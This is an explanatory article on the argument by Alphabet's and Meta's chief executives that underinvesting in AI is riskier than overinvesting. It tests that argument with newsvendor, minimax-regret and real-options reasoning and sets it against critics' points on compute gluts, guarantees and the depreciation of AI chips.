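# "The risk of underinvesting is greater": the asymmetry argument for AI spending

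## What Pichai and Zuckerberg said

The asymmetry argument for AI spending is that a company should lean towards investing too much in artificial intelligence because it would lose more by investing too little. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, made this argument to stock-market analysts in July 2024. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave his own version on a podcast in September 2025. Alphabet and Meta, along with Amazon and Microsoft, are the four main hyperscalers, the companies that operate data centres on the largest scale. In October 2026 the four expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the year.

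### What the money buys

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets it will use for years. Hyperscalers' capex goes mainly on chips, servers, networking equipment, and the data centres that house, power and cool them. These assets provide compute, the capacity to train AI models and run them for users. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of hyperscalers' capex, quotes Alphabet's breakdown of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. About 65% went on servers and networking equipment, which Alphabet generally expects to use for six years, and 35% went on data centres, with expected lives of seven to 40 years.

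On Meta's earnings call for the second quarter of 2024, Zuckerberg said that training Llama 4, the company's next AI model, would probably take almost ten times the compute used for Llama 3 (Fortune, 2024). He could not say how the trend would continue over several generations of models, but given the long lead times for building capacity, he said, "I'd rather risk building capacity before it is needed, rather than too late".

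The contracts reflect long lead times. Meta has taken a 20% share in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and according to Fitzgerald it will start paying rent on the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet started. Suppliers can also be late. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because outside providers had delayed handing over capacity. A hyperscaler therefore has to decide how much to build well before it knows how much its customers will want, and it can build too much or too little.

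### The exchange of 23 July 2024

Barclays analyst Ross Sandler raised this worry on Alphabet's results call for the second quarter of 2024. The company's transcript, *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), records Sandler saying that the industry had been "underbuilt" a year earlier, was now doing better at meeting demand, and might be overbuilt the next year if capex kept growing at the same rate. Sandler asked whether Pichai thought that was a fair description, and how Alphabet was thinking about the return on the capital it was investing. A second question was whether AI models were about to stop improving for lack of new training data.

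Pichai did not say whether the description was fair, and gave no figure for the return. He said AI was at an early stage, was used across Search, YouTube and the company's other services, and drove growth in the cloud business, where Google rents computing to other firms. In such a transition, he said, "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He ended the sentence with "for us here", which people who quote it usually leave out.

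Those words limit the claim to Alphabet's own position. The company then had six products with more than two billion monthly users each, a cloud business with quarterly revenue above $10 billion, and $101 billion in cash and marketable securities. A firm with a single AI product and borrowed money could not rely on the same argument.

Pichai's two reasons depend on that position. The infrastructure is "widely useful for us", so Alphabet can use the servers elsewhere in the company if the AI customers they were bought for never appear. It also has a long useful life, which gives Alphabet time to grow into a surplus, or "work through that", as Pichai put it. Both points concern what economists would call residual value, and an overbuild costs less when surplus capacity is still worth more to its owner through other uses, rental or sale.

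Pichai said much less about the risk of underinvesting. He said that failing to invest "to be at the front" had "much more significant downsides", but he did not name them. One can be inferred from the opening of his answer. If AI changes how people search, a company that earns most of its money from search advertising has its main business at risk. This inference is reasonable, but it does not provide an estimate of the larger risk or support the word "dramatically".

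The claim about long lives also fits data centres better than servers, which have shorter lives. Servers were the largest part of the $13 billion Alphabet spent on capex that quarter, followed by data centres.

Pichai answered the question about a wall in model improvement by saying that "regardless of how that plays out", enough optimisations were under way to keep the models getting better, and a lot of work remained in turning them into products. On this account, the case for spending did not depend on ever larger models continuing to bring improvements at the old rate. Pichai did not promise early revenue either. Earlier on the same call, he had told another analyst that revenue from AI in consumer products "is something we will have to earn", and said of business customers that "these things take time".

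### The Access interview

Zuckerberg took a similar position in a July 2024 interview with Bloomberg, which the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes. He saw "a meaningful chance" that many companies were overbuilding and would later find they had spent billions of dollars more than they had to. But he thought they were all deciding rationally, because a company that fell behind would be "out of position" for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

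The sums had grown by the time the better-known version of the argument appeared. On 4 September 2025, at a White House dinner, Zuckerberg told President Trump that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. The figure covers more than AI data centres, though reports often treat it as a budget for them. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, later called it "the total envelope" of the company's US investment plans, including business operations (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). A microphone also caught Zuckerberg apologising to Trump after the announcement for not knowing "what number you wanted to go with", which is a reason for caution about the figure.

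Two weeks later, on 18 September, Alex Heath interviewed Zuckerberg about Meta's plans in *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*, an episode of the technology podcast Access (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025). Heath asked whether there might be an AI bubble, and published the reply in *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, in the newsletter Sources. Zuckerberg thought a bubble "quite possible". He said railways and internet fibre had both turned out to be very valuable, in most cases more so than their promoters had hoped, but companies had taken on too much debt. When the economy stumbled or demand lagged for a couple of years, many of them failed and their assets sold cheaply. AI might be an exception if the models kept improving and demand kept growing, and then "maybe there is no collapse".

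Zuckerberg described the cheap assets after a crash as a "great opportunity to go buy more", which is how a crash looks to a company that expects to survive it. This is in slight tension with the rest of his case for spending now, since anyone who thinks a crash is likely has some reason to wait and buy then. Zuckerberg finds waiting unattractive because of superintelligence.

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Meta had set up a laboratory that year to build it, and Zuckerberg had called superintelligence "in sight" in a statement a few weeks before the podcast. Fortune (2025) noted that the idea closely matched Meta's existing business, because Zuckerberg described a personal assistant that would help people reach their own goals, while rival companies talked about scientific or economic breakthroughs. The assistant would work partly through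 glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears.

Zuckerberg said that if Meta ended up "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars", that would be "very unfortunate", but "the risk is higher on the other side". He gave the example of a company that plans its data centres on the assumption that superintelligence will be possible in five years, when it turns out to be possible in three. The company then lacks compute when it matters most, and lead times prevent it from quickly buying more. Zuckerberg again described this as being "out of position", this time on the technology he said would create the most value in history.

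Zuckerberg did not work through the opposite mistake, in which a company builds for year three and superintelligence comes in year five. The company would then have capacity two years before it was needed, and the chips would age in the meantime. The argument holds only if that loss is smaller than the loss from building too late. It probably is if a two-year delay at the start shuts a company out for good, but it may well not be if latecomers can catch up. In his example, Zuckerberg assumes that they can't, without arguing for it.

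The couple of hundred billion dollars that Zuckerberg was prepared to misspend is a large sum even for Meta. Earlier in 2025, in *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, which the payments company Stripe published, he put Meta's capex at $65 billion to $70 billion a year. The sum was therefore about three years of capex, and about a third of the $600 billion pledge.

Like Pichai, Zuckerberg limited the claim. Rani Molla, in *Zuckerberg*, quotes him as saying that the risk, "at least for a company like Meta", lies "probably in not being aggressive enough rather than being somewhat too aggressive". "Somewhat" restricts the comparison to a moderate overshoot, so he was not justifying unlimited overspending. He also restricted the claim to companies like Meta, which has a profitable advertising business. Lazarus (2025), in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*, reports that Zuckerberg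 acknowledged Meta's survival does not depend on AI succeeding, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money. A year before, he had made a broader claim to Bloomberg, that every company investing was making a rational decision.

### A technology shift and an arrival date

Commentators tend to cite the two statements as one argument. They share a shape, but they need different things to be true.

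Pichai's claim is about a shift in technology that affects products Alphabet already sells. He gives no date and no threshold that AI has to cross. Even if progress were slow and superintelligence never came, better models could still improve Search and bring in cloud customers, and the servers could still do other work. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence, found none from Alphabet in its results for the third quarter of 2026. Pichai's claim would be refuted by evidence that the surplus computing capacity has few other uses, or that it wears out or goes out of date before Alphabet can absorb it.

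Zuckerberg's argument depends on timing. The three-or-five-years example works only if superintelligence could arrive that soon and being late does lasting damage. Someone who expects it in 20 years can accept everything Zuckerberg said about its importance and still see no reason to build for year three. Zuckerberg acknowledged this dependence in the Stripe conversation, saying that at such levels of spending, "you'd like it to come when you think it's going to come". He also said that the more Meta worked on AI, the more often the things it expected seemed to "happen sooner", and that the more ambitious forecasts had been the better ones in recent years. That is some evidence about the pace of AI, but weak evidence about when it will reach one particular threshold.

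Pichai defended overinvestment by saying that not much of the money would be lost, while Zuckerberg said the loss would be worth bearing. Zuckerberg didn't list fallback uses for spare compute until the following month. His argument depends on a riskier premise, but the prize is bigger, so it can justify more waste. Neither estimated the cost of building too little.

### The sums since then

In 2024, Pichai was defending capex of $13 billion a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion, almost four times as much and more than double the $24 billion of a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). His claim that underinvesting is the greater risk does not automatically hold at this level of spending, because the risk of overinvesting grows with the investment. A company can use a few billion dollars' worth of idle servers in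 its other businesses far more easily than a hundred billion dollars' worth.

The four companies together spent over $210 billion in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for all of 2026 rose sharply between January and July and have hardly changed since.

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
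| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

*Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same total range, and *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) places the year's spending at nearly three times the 2024 level.

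These totals overstate the spending on AI. Amazon's capex in the third quarter was $78.7 billion. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion of that, and about $27.6 billion went to the rest of the company, including its very large retail business. The cloud division also serves customers who want ordinary computing and storage. Alphabet's total is closer to its AI spending, since the company attributes the vast majority of its capex to technical infrastructure that supports its AI investments. No company publishes an exact split between AI and other capex, so the combined figure is best read as an upper limit.

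The companies have not yet given totals for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Gerut reports that Alphabet's capex is expected to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, puts the total at $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027.

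The most recent forecast, dated 1 December 2026, is from the credit-rating agency Moody's. It covers the four hyperscalers, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing. 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the forecast as $800 billion in capital spending for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. Moody's does not expect demand for AI computing to weaken in 2027, but it expects chip shortages and limited power supply to make data centres slower and more expensive to build.

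## The case for building early

Six weeks after the Access interview, Zuckerberg addressed the mistake of building for superintelligence that then arrives late, which he had passed over on the podcast. He told investors on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five years, seven years or longer. He said Meta would "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic of these dates.

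If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra compute in its existing business, to choose better posts and advertisements for people on Facebook and Instagram. If that left a surplus, Meta could sell it, since outside companies were asking almost every week for computing capacity or paid access to its AI. In the "very worst case", Meta would have built a couple of years too early, and would take "some loss and depreciation" and slow new construction until it needed the capacity it had.

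The advertising fallback has the best support. Zuckerberg said that Meta kept building to an assumption it thought was aggressive, and still found profitable uses for more compute than it had. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) attributes a 15.7% rise in Facebook conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) to improved advertising models. Meta did not say how much compute this took. A good return on the most promising uses also doesn't guarantee a good return on the last chips installed, which is the return that matters if Meta has a surplus. When an analyst asked in October 2025 for early test results that gave Meta confidence in its return on capex, Susan Li, the finance chief, pointed to strong growth in conversions but gave no rate of return.

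Waiting for demand to absorb surplus capacity works well only while demand grows fast. A company with 40% more capacity than it needs will fill it in one year if demand grows 40% a year, but in three and a half years if demand grows 10% a year. The longer wait is more relevant because a surplus is most likely to appear when growth has slowed.

Zuckerberg also gave a reason why being late would be so damaging. He expected the company that was best at each AI capability to "get a large amount of the potential value", and companies that only matched others to get far less. In the same answer, he doubted that any single company would be best at everything. If so, a company that falls behind in one capability could still lead in another.

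### Jassy's version

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, made a similar case in October 2026 without relying on superintelligence. Fitzgerald quotes him as calling AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity". Jassy conceded that it might be more convenient to spread the capital spending over 25 years, but said the opportunity did not come in that form. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's conference call, reports that he also said Amazon had to invest to keep its lead.

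The estimate of the opportunity's size is Jassy's own. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy expects Amazon Web Services (AWS) to grow 40% in each of the next two years and to become a $1 trillion business in five to ten years. AWS now has annual sales of $184 billion. It would have to grow 40% a year to reach $1 trillion in five years, or about 18% a year to reach it in ten.

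Jassy has firmer evidence of demand than Zuckerberg does. In Amazon's summary of his 2026 letter to shareholders, he says the company is not spending about $200 billion "on a hunch", because customers have already committed to a substantial portion of the capacity. OpenAI alone has committed more than $100 billion. To the extent that Amazon is filling orders, it does not need the asymmetry argument. But the orders have value only if customers can pay for them, and OpenAI still depends on raising money.

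Amazon also has to commit early. It pays for land, buildings and chips six to 24 months before it can bill anyone for using them, and Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, reports that Amazon has planned its capital expenditure (capex) for the next eight to ten quarters. Jassy cites as precedent AWS's first period of rapid growth, when capex also cut into free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capex. Amazon liked how that turned out, but it is one case, and Amazon pioneered that market.

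### How much extra to build

Zuckerberg's fallbacks suggest that surplus capacity costs Meta little, and his remark about the best company suggests that a shortage costs it a lot. The critical-fractile rule is a way to calculate how much to build from the costs of a surplus and a shortage.

Textbooks introduce the rule as the solution to the "newsvendor" problem, in which a newspaper seller has to order papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses the purchase price of each unsold copy and the profit on each sale missed for lack of a copy. The economist Francis Edgeworth used the same reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should keep in reserve.

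The way to solve it is to consider one unit at a time. Suppose a company has planned a certain capacity and is considering one more unit. If demand turns out to be higher than the planned capacity, the extra unit avoids the cost of a shortage. Otherwise it adds the cost of a surplus. The unit is worth building as long as the first cost, multiplied by its probability, is larger than the second cost multiplied by its own. With each unit added, it becomes less likely that demand will exceed capacity, and the company should stop when the two sides are equal. At that point:

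Probability that demand does not exceed capacity = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

Say a missing unit costs 4 and an idle one costs 1. Then 4 ÷ (4 + 1) is 0.8, and the company should build to the 80th percentile of demand. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 units, that means 80 units, well above the average demand of 50. With 80 units, the company would lose an average of 40, counting both idle and missing units. It would lose an average of 62.5 if it built for average demand, and 50 if it built 100 units.

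This is the strongest form of the executives' case because it justifies a large safety margin without relying on optimism. A company that builds 80 units in this example will have idle capacity four times out of five, even though it has made the best possible decision. Empty data centres in 2028 would therefore not by themselves prove that Pichai or Zuckerberg had chosen badly.

The rule also limits how much to build, which "the risk of underinvesting is greater" does not. A company that knows only that a shortage costs more than a surplus can conclude that it should build for more than the median forecast of demand, but not how much more. If an idle unit costs 2 in the example instead of 1, the best capacity falls from 80 units to 67. Zuckerberg wanted to be ready for "the most optimistic cases". If that means the most demanding 5% of outcomes, a missing unit would have to cost at least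 19 times as much as an idle one to justify the spending, and he has said nothing to support such a ratio.

AI capacity fits the rule imperfectly. The simple version assumes that every idle unit costs the same, but a company will fill its most profitable alternative uses first, so each additional idle server costs it more, which is a reason to stop adding capacity sooner. However, a server still has value a year later, so a company whose demand is growing loses less from a surplus than a newspaper seller, whose unsold papers are worthless the next day. The rule also averages over outcomes, which makes sense for a company that can survive the worst of them.

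### Three years or five

The rule requires probabilities, and nobody has reliable ones for the arrival of superintelligence. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, does not require them. A decision-maker works out how far each choice could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, then picks the one whose worst shortfall is smallest.

Zuckerberg's example from the podcast has two choices and two possible dates. The cost of building too early is the roughly $200 billion he was prepared to misspend. L is the loss from building too late, which he did not estimate.

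| | Superintelligence in three years | Superintelligence in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Build for year three | No regret | $200 billion |
| Build for year five | L | No regret |

The worst regret from building early is $200 billion, and the worst from building late is L. Under minimax regret, Meta should build early if L is more than $200 billion. This is very close to what Zuckerberg said, and L could easily exceed that amount for a company of Meta's size.

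Building early is much harder to justify if the three-year date is unlikely. If the chance of that date is p, the expected loss is p × L from building late and (1 − p) × $200 billion from building early. At p = 50%, L must still exceed $200 billion for building early to have the lower expected loss. The threshold rises to $600 billion at 25% and $1,800 billion at 10%, which is more than seven years of Meta's revenue at the mid-2026 rate. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so it gives the same answer even if p is one in a million.

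Pichai and Zuckerberg both compare the sizes of two losses but leave out how likely each one is. If one loss is nine times as large as another but less than a ninth as likely, its expected value is smaller, and it isn't worth risking the other loss to avoid it. Minimax regret is a reasonable way to decide when the probabilities are completely unknown, but few people are that uncertain about AI. Zuckerberg himself told investors the range of other people's forecasts, and said elsewhere that the ambitious ones had been more accurate.

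Minimax regret also favors building only part of the capacity early, if a company has that option. If both losses scale with the part built, Meta minimizes its worst regret by building a share of L ÷ (L + 200) for year three, with L in billions. For L = $800 billion that is 80%, the same answer as in the newsvendor example, because the ratio of the losses is again four to one.

L could plausibly be $1,800 billion. If a market has sales of $1 trillion a year, as Jassy expects AWS alone to have, and a profit margin of 20%, a company shut out of it for nine years loses that much profit. But if the company can catch up in two years, the loss is closer to $400 billion, and with a 10% chance of the early date, building for year three no longer pays.

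### The value of waiting

In the table, Meta has to choose now, but in practice it can also wait and learn more. Economists have long argued that this option is valuable when a company can't get its money back. In their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give the example of a factory that costs $1,600 and produces one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of $600, so it looks worthwhile if the company ignores the option to wait. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $773 in today's money. The company therefore gives up $173 by building now, which is the value of being able to avoid a bad investment.

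On this view, uncertainty about AI is a reason to build later, the opposite of what Zuckerberg concluded. The objection is serious because a hyperscaler can't easily undo its spending, and it would learn a lot about demand by waiting a year.

The usual reply is that rivals won't wait. In the widget example, suppose that a company that builds now is safe from competitors, while one that waits may lose the whole opportunity to them. Waiting is then the worse choice if the chance of losing it is above 22%. Steven Grenadier modelled the general case in *Option Exercise Games* (2002) and found that competition rapidly erodes the value of waiting. With enough competitors, companies invest when a project barely covers its cost. This supports the executives' decision to build quickly but not their hopes of a large return, because the competition that makes waiting worthless also removes most of the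 profit from going first.

Meta's plans lie in between. In July 2026, Li, its finance chief, said Meta was trying to get as much capacity as possible for 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and beyond, it was preparing data centre sites and networks but leaving decisions about servers until it knew more about its needs. If Meta's costs split roughly as Alphabet's do, with about two-thirds going on servers and networking, it can leave much of its later spending undecided while shortening the time it would need to catch up. Li had told investors in October 2025 that Meta wanted "option value", so she accepts the argument for waiting, at least for the years that are hardest to predict.

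### What too little capacity has cost so far

Sandler worried in July 2024 that the industry might be overbuilt a year later, which was reasonable but did not come true. In October 2025 Li said that Meta wished it had more capacity. Amazon reported in 2026 that it lacked the capacity to meet all demand, and that two large customers had each asked to buy all of that year's capacity on one of its processors. In July, Pichai described Google as still "supply constrained" (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026), and Li said that the industry "has underbuilt historically". *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

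All of these people have an interest in making demand look strong, but their sales support their claims. Growth has sped up at all three large cloud businesses.

| Cloud business | Growth in third quarter of 2025 | Growth in third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 20% | 39% |
| Google Cloud | 34% | 103% |
| Microsoft Azure | 40% | 48% |

The earlier figures come from Amazon (2025) and, for its two rivals, from Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings* (2025). Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports that sales of systems built on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, were "a meaningful contributor" to Google's 103% growth. Google now installs some of these systems in customers' own data centres, so part of the increase comes from hardware sales, which are little evidence of demand for space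 in Google's data centres. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said growth was very strong without them but gave no figure.

A company with more capacity in 2025 and 2026 would therefore probably have sold it, and Pichai's decision to keep spending in 2024 looks good in hindsight. The cost of the shortage is harder to determine because no company has published an estimate of the sales it missed. Some of those sales were only postponed. Google Cloud had $514 billion of contracted work still to deliver in mid-2026, and AWS had $578 billion in the autumn. Much of this work is in contracts that were always going to run for years, so it doesn't measure the shortage, but these customers have not left for good.

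A cloud company that is short of capacity can also rent some from a neocloud, a smaller firm such as CoreWeave. According to Millward, Jassy told analysts that this gives an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower than leasing data centres long term. He was explaining why Amazon was better placed than its rivals, so he had no reason to understate the gap. But a lower margin for a few years is a limited loss, far smaller than missing out on AI.

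Microsoft is the closest thing to a test of what happens to a company that holds back. In February and March 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled some data centre leases and withdrawn from other projects. By October 2026 it was short of capacity. The cancelled leases may have contributed, since that space could have been in use by then. But Amazon and Google also reported shortages that year, and Hood said that late deliveries by outside providers had held back some of the latest quarter's capex, which is a different problem from having ordered too little. Azure also grew faster than it had a year earlier. The slowdown may have lost Microsoft some sales, but it has not visibly weakened the company's position.

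Amazon did lose some ground. In the third quarter of 2025 AWS grew much more slowly than its two rivals, and its sales were 2.2 times those of Google Cloud. A year later they were 1.5 times as large, partly because of Google's TPU sales. It isn't clear how much of the loss was due to capacity and how much to Google's better AI products. But AWS has nearly doubled its growth rate since then, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company that falls behind stays behind.

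Jassy doesn't believe in that idea either. People always assume that the early leader will be the only thing anyone uses, he said on the October 2026 call, "and it's never the case". His example was TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI models, which many had expected to dominate until Meta's PyTorch overtook it. Jassy expects six to eight models to be good enough for at least 95% of work within two or three years. He has a commercial reason to say so, because Amazon sells access to many companies' models. But if he is right, Zuckerberg's premise about the best company doesn't hold for most of the market.

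In July 2026 Li, Meta's finance chief, further weakened the premise by saying that Meta's reach would allow it to offer valuable AI products "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier". She also said that being at the frontier would open up new markets. By her account, if Meta came late, it would miss some opportunities but keep its main business.

If there is a more lasting loss, it is most likely in Google's search business. Search growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and Chittum cites investors' fears that AI is taking business from it. Pichai's 2024 answer seemed to refer to this danger. But Google was spending more on AI than ever, so the slowdown is not evidence of harm from building too little.

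Superintelligence could be different from cloud computing or search. A company whose AI outperformed its own researchers might use it to improve the next model, and so keep widening its lead. In that case, being two years late could do permanent damage, even though being a year late to cloud computing did not. Zuckerberg's argument depends on something like this being true, and we can't tell from 2026 sales figures whether it is.

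## The case that overbuilding costs more than they say

Zuckerberg put the cost of building too early at a couple of hundred billion dollars, and Pichai expected surplus infrastructure to keep much of its value. People who see a bubble think these losses would be larger. They argue that in a slump, a company would struggle to rent out its spare compute, its chips would go out of date while it waited for demand to return, and it might run short of cash first.

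### The critics since 2024

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published the best-known calculation in June 2024, a month before Pichai's remark. He started with the $150 billion a year that Nvidia was on course to earn from AI chips. He doubled it because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled it again because the companies using the chips need a profit margin. AI would therefore have to bring in $600 billion in revenue to pay for a year's chips. Even on generous assumptions, he could find only about $100 billion of that revenue.

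In the same month, Jim Covello, head of global stock research at Goldman Sachs, asked what $1 trillion problem AI would solve. He thought AI cost too much for simple work and was not designed for the complex problems that would justify the price.

Covello underestimated the technology. Two years later, companies were paying for AI agents that write software, a market Zuckerberg said had grown very quickly. Cahn's question is harder to settle because spending has grown along with revenue. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, reports that the four hyperscalers, Oracle and SpaceX were together investing at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. By Cahn's method, AI would have to bring in $2 trillion to pay for one year of that spending. Spread over the six years Alphabet expects its servers to last, that is about $333 billion a year, and each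 further year of spending at that rate adds the same amount. The true requirement is lower because some of the money goes to ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's retail business.

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have since raised the same concern. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the financing of AI is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one part of the financial system is more likely to spread. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the bank's governor, sees a danger if markets have overvalued the returns or profits arrive late.

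The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* warns that competition could cut AI companies' profit margins, and that investment and share prices could then fall even if AI made the economy more productive. This warning is harder to answer than Covello's. Better models would not protect the companies, because customers would keep most of the benefit.

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend over $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, according to *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That averages 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than railways, the electricity grid or the internet took. Spending on this scale isn't necessarily a bubble, and neither the IMF nor the Bank of England predicts a crash.

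### What spare compute would sell for

Zuckerberg's plan to sell surplus compute protects Meta well if its own AI products fail while other companies' products succeed, because Meta can rent its servers to those companies at a good price. The plan offers little protection if customers everywhere want less AI than the industry expected. All the builders will then have spare servers at the same time, and rents will fall just when Meta needs customers for its own.

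A glut that lowers rents also lowers the amount a company should build. In the earlier newsvendor example, a missing unit cost 4 and an idle one cost 1, so the company should build to the 80th percentile of demand. Suppose the idle unit costs only 1 because the company paid 5 for it and can rent it out for 4. If a glut cuts the rent to 1, the idle unit costs 4, as much as a missing one. The target percentile is then 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or 0.5, so the company should build 50 units instead of 80. A company that builds 80 because it trusts the old rent will expect to lose an average of 40 but will lose an average of 136. If it had built 50, its average loss would have been 100.

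The calculation should therefore use the rent a company could get when it has a surplus. In July 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was getting many offers for its compute, at prices well above what it had paid. But he also said on that call that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", and an analyst pointed out that Meta was itself buying capacity from other companies. The offers show that Meta would have lost nothing by building more in 2025. They are weak evidence of what it could charge in a glut, when the companies making these offers would probably have spare servers of their own.

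Meta could protect itself by signing long contracts to sell compute at today's prices. But it would then have less for its own use if superintelligence arrived early, the possibility that led it to build so much. Zuckerberg has chosen to keep most of it. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed* that Zuckerberg said it would be "foolish" to sell all of the compute for a short-term profit, and that he expected a much higher margin from selling AI services that run on it. He may well be right, but keeping the compute leaves Meta exposed if compute prices fall in a slump.

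Some contracts would add to the losses in a glut. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found that Alphabet's guarantees, which support data centres and power equipment owned by other firms, came to $98.5 billion in its quarterly filing. Alphabet has to pay if the tenants of those data centres can't. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) mentions a $28 billion residual-value guarantee from Meta, which is a promise to compensate the owner of a leased asset if it is worth less than an agreed amount. The investors who asked for the guarantee evidently did not want to rely on the resale value of a data centre. Meta would owe money on it in the same slump that left its own servers idle.

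Owners can do very badly even when their technology succeeds, as happened with railways and optical fibre. After the American financial panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of the country's track went into receivership, though most of the trains kept running. Global Crossing spent billions of dollars on undersea fibre-optic cables and filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, and the cables went on carrying traffic.

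Surplus capacity remains after its owners go bankrupt. A company that buys a bankrupt firm's cable for a fraction of what it cost to lay can make a profit at prices too low for a competitor that paid in full. Zuckerberg sees a crash as a chance to buy cheap data centres, but other companies could buy them too and then undercut Meta.

### How long AI chips stay useful

Railway track and glass fibre last for decades, so the buyers of a bankrupt network could wait for demand to catch up. Only part of an AI data centre lasts that long. About 65% of Alphabet's technical spending goes on servers and networking equipment with a six-year life.

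Depreciation is the yearly accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its expected useful life. If the same split applies to the roughly $200 billion that Alphabet expects to invest in 2026, about $130 billion will go on servers and networking. After three years of buying at that rate, the yearly charge would be $65 billion if the equipment lasts six years, but $130 billion if it lasts three. Alphabet's operating profit is about $160 billion a year, so overestimating how long the equipment lasts could make profits look much better than they are.

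In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of understating depreciation by assuming their equipment will last too long. He thought two or three years was realistic for AI chips. The companies disagree about how long servers last. At the start of 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI. In the same month Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years, which reduced that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Shaping Tomorrow puts the useful life of AI hardware at four to six years.

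Rents for old chips suggest that Burry was too pessimistic, at least so far. In mid-October 2026, four years after Nvidia's H100 went on sale, customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent one, and suppliers were advertising it at a median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The newer B200 rented for an estimated $9.52 an hour at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The measures are not strictly comparable, but an H100 seems to earn roughly a third as much as a B200.

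An owner will keep an old chip running as long as the rent covers electricity and upkeep. That is easy when customers can't get enough compute, but would be much harder in a glut. Where power is scarce, the owner may also prefer to replace the old chip with a newer one that does more work with the same electricity. H100 rents have the same weakness as Meta's offers when used as evidence, because the chip has not yet been through a slump.

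Falling rents also make it costlier to build too early. Suppose a chip lasts six years and its rent falls by 25% a year. If the chip sits idle for its first two years, its owner loses 53% of the rent it could have earned. Zuckerberg described the worst case as building "a couple of years" too early, which could cost more than half of the chip's value even though two years is only a third of its life.

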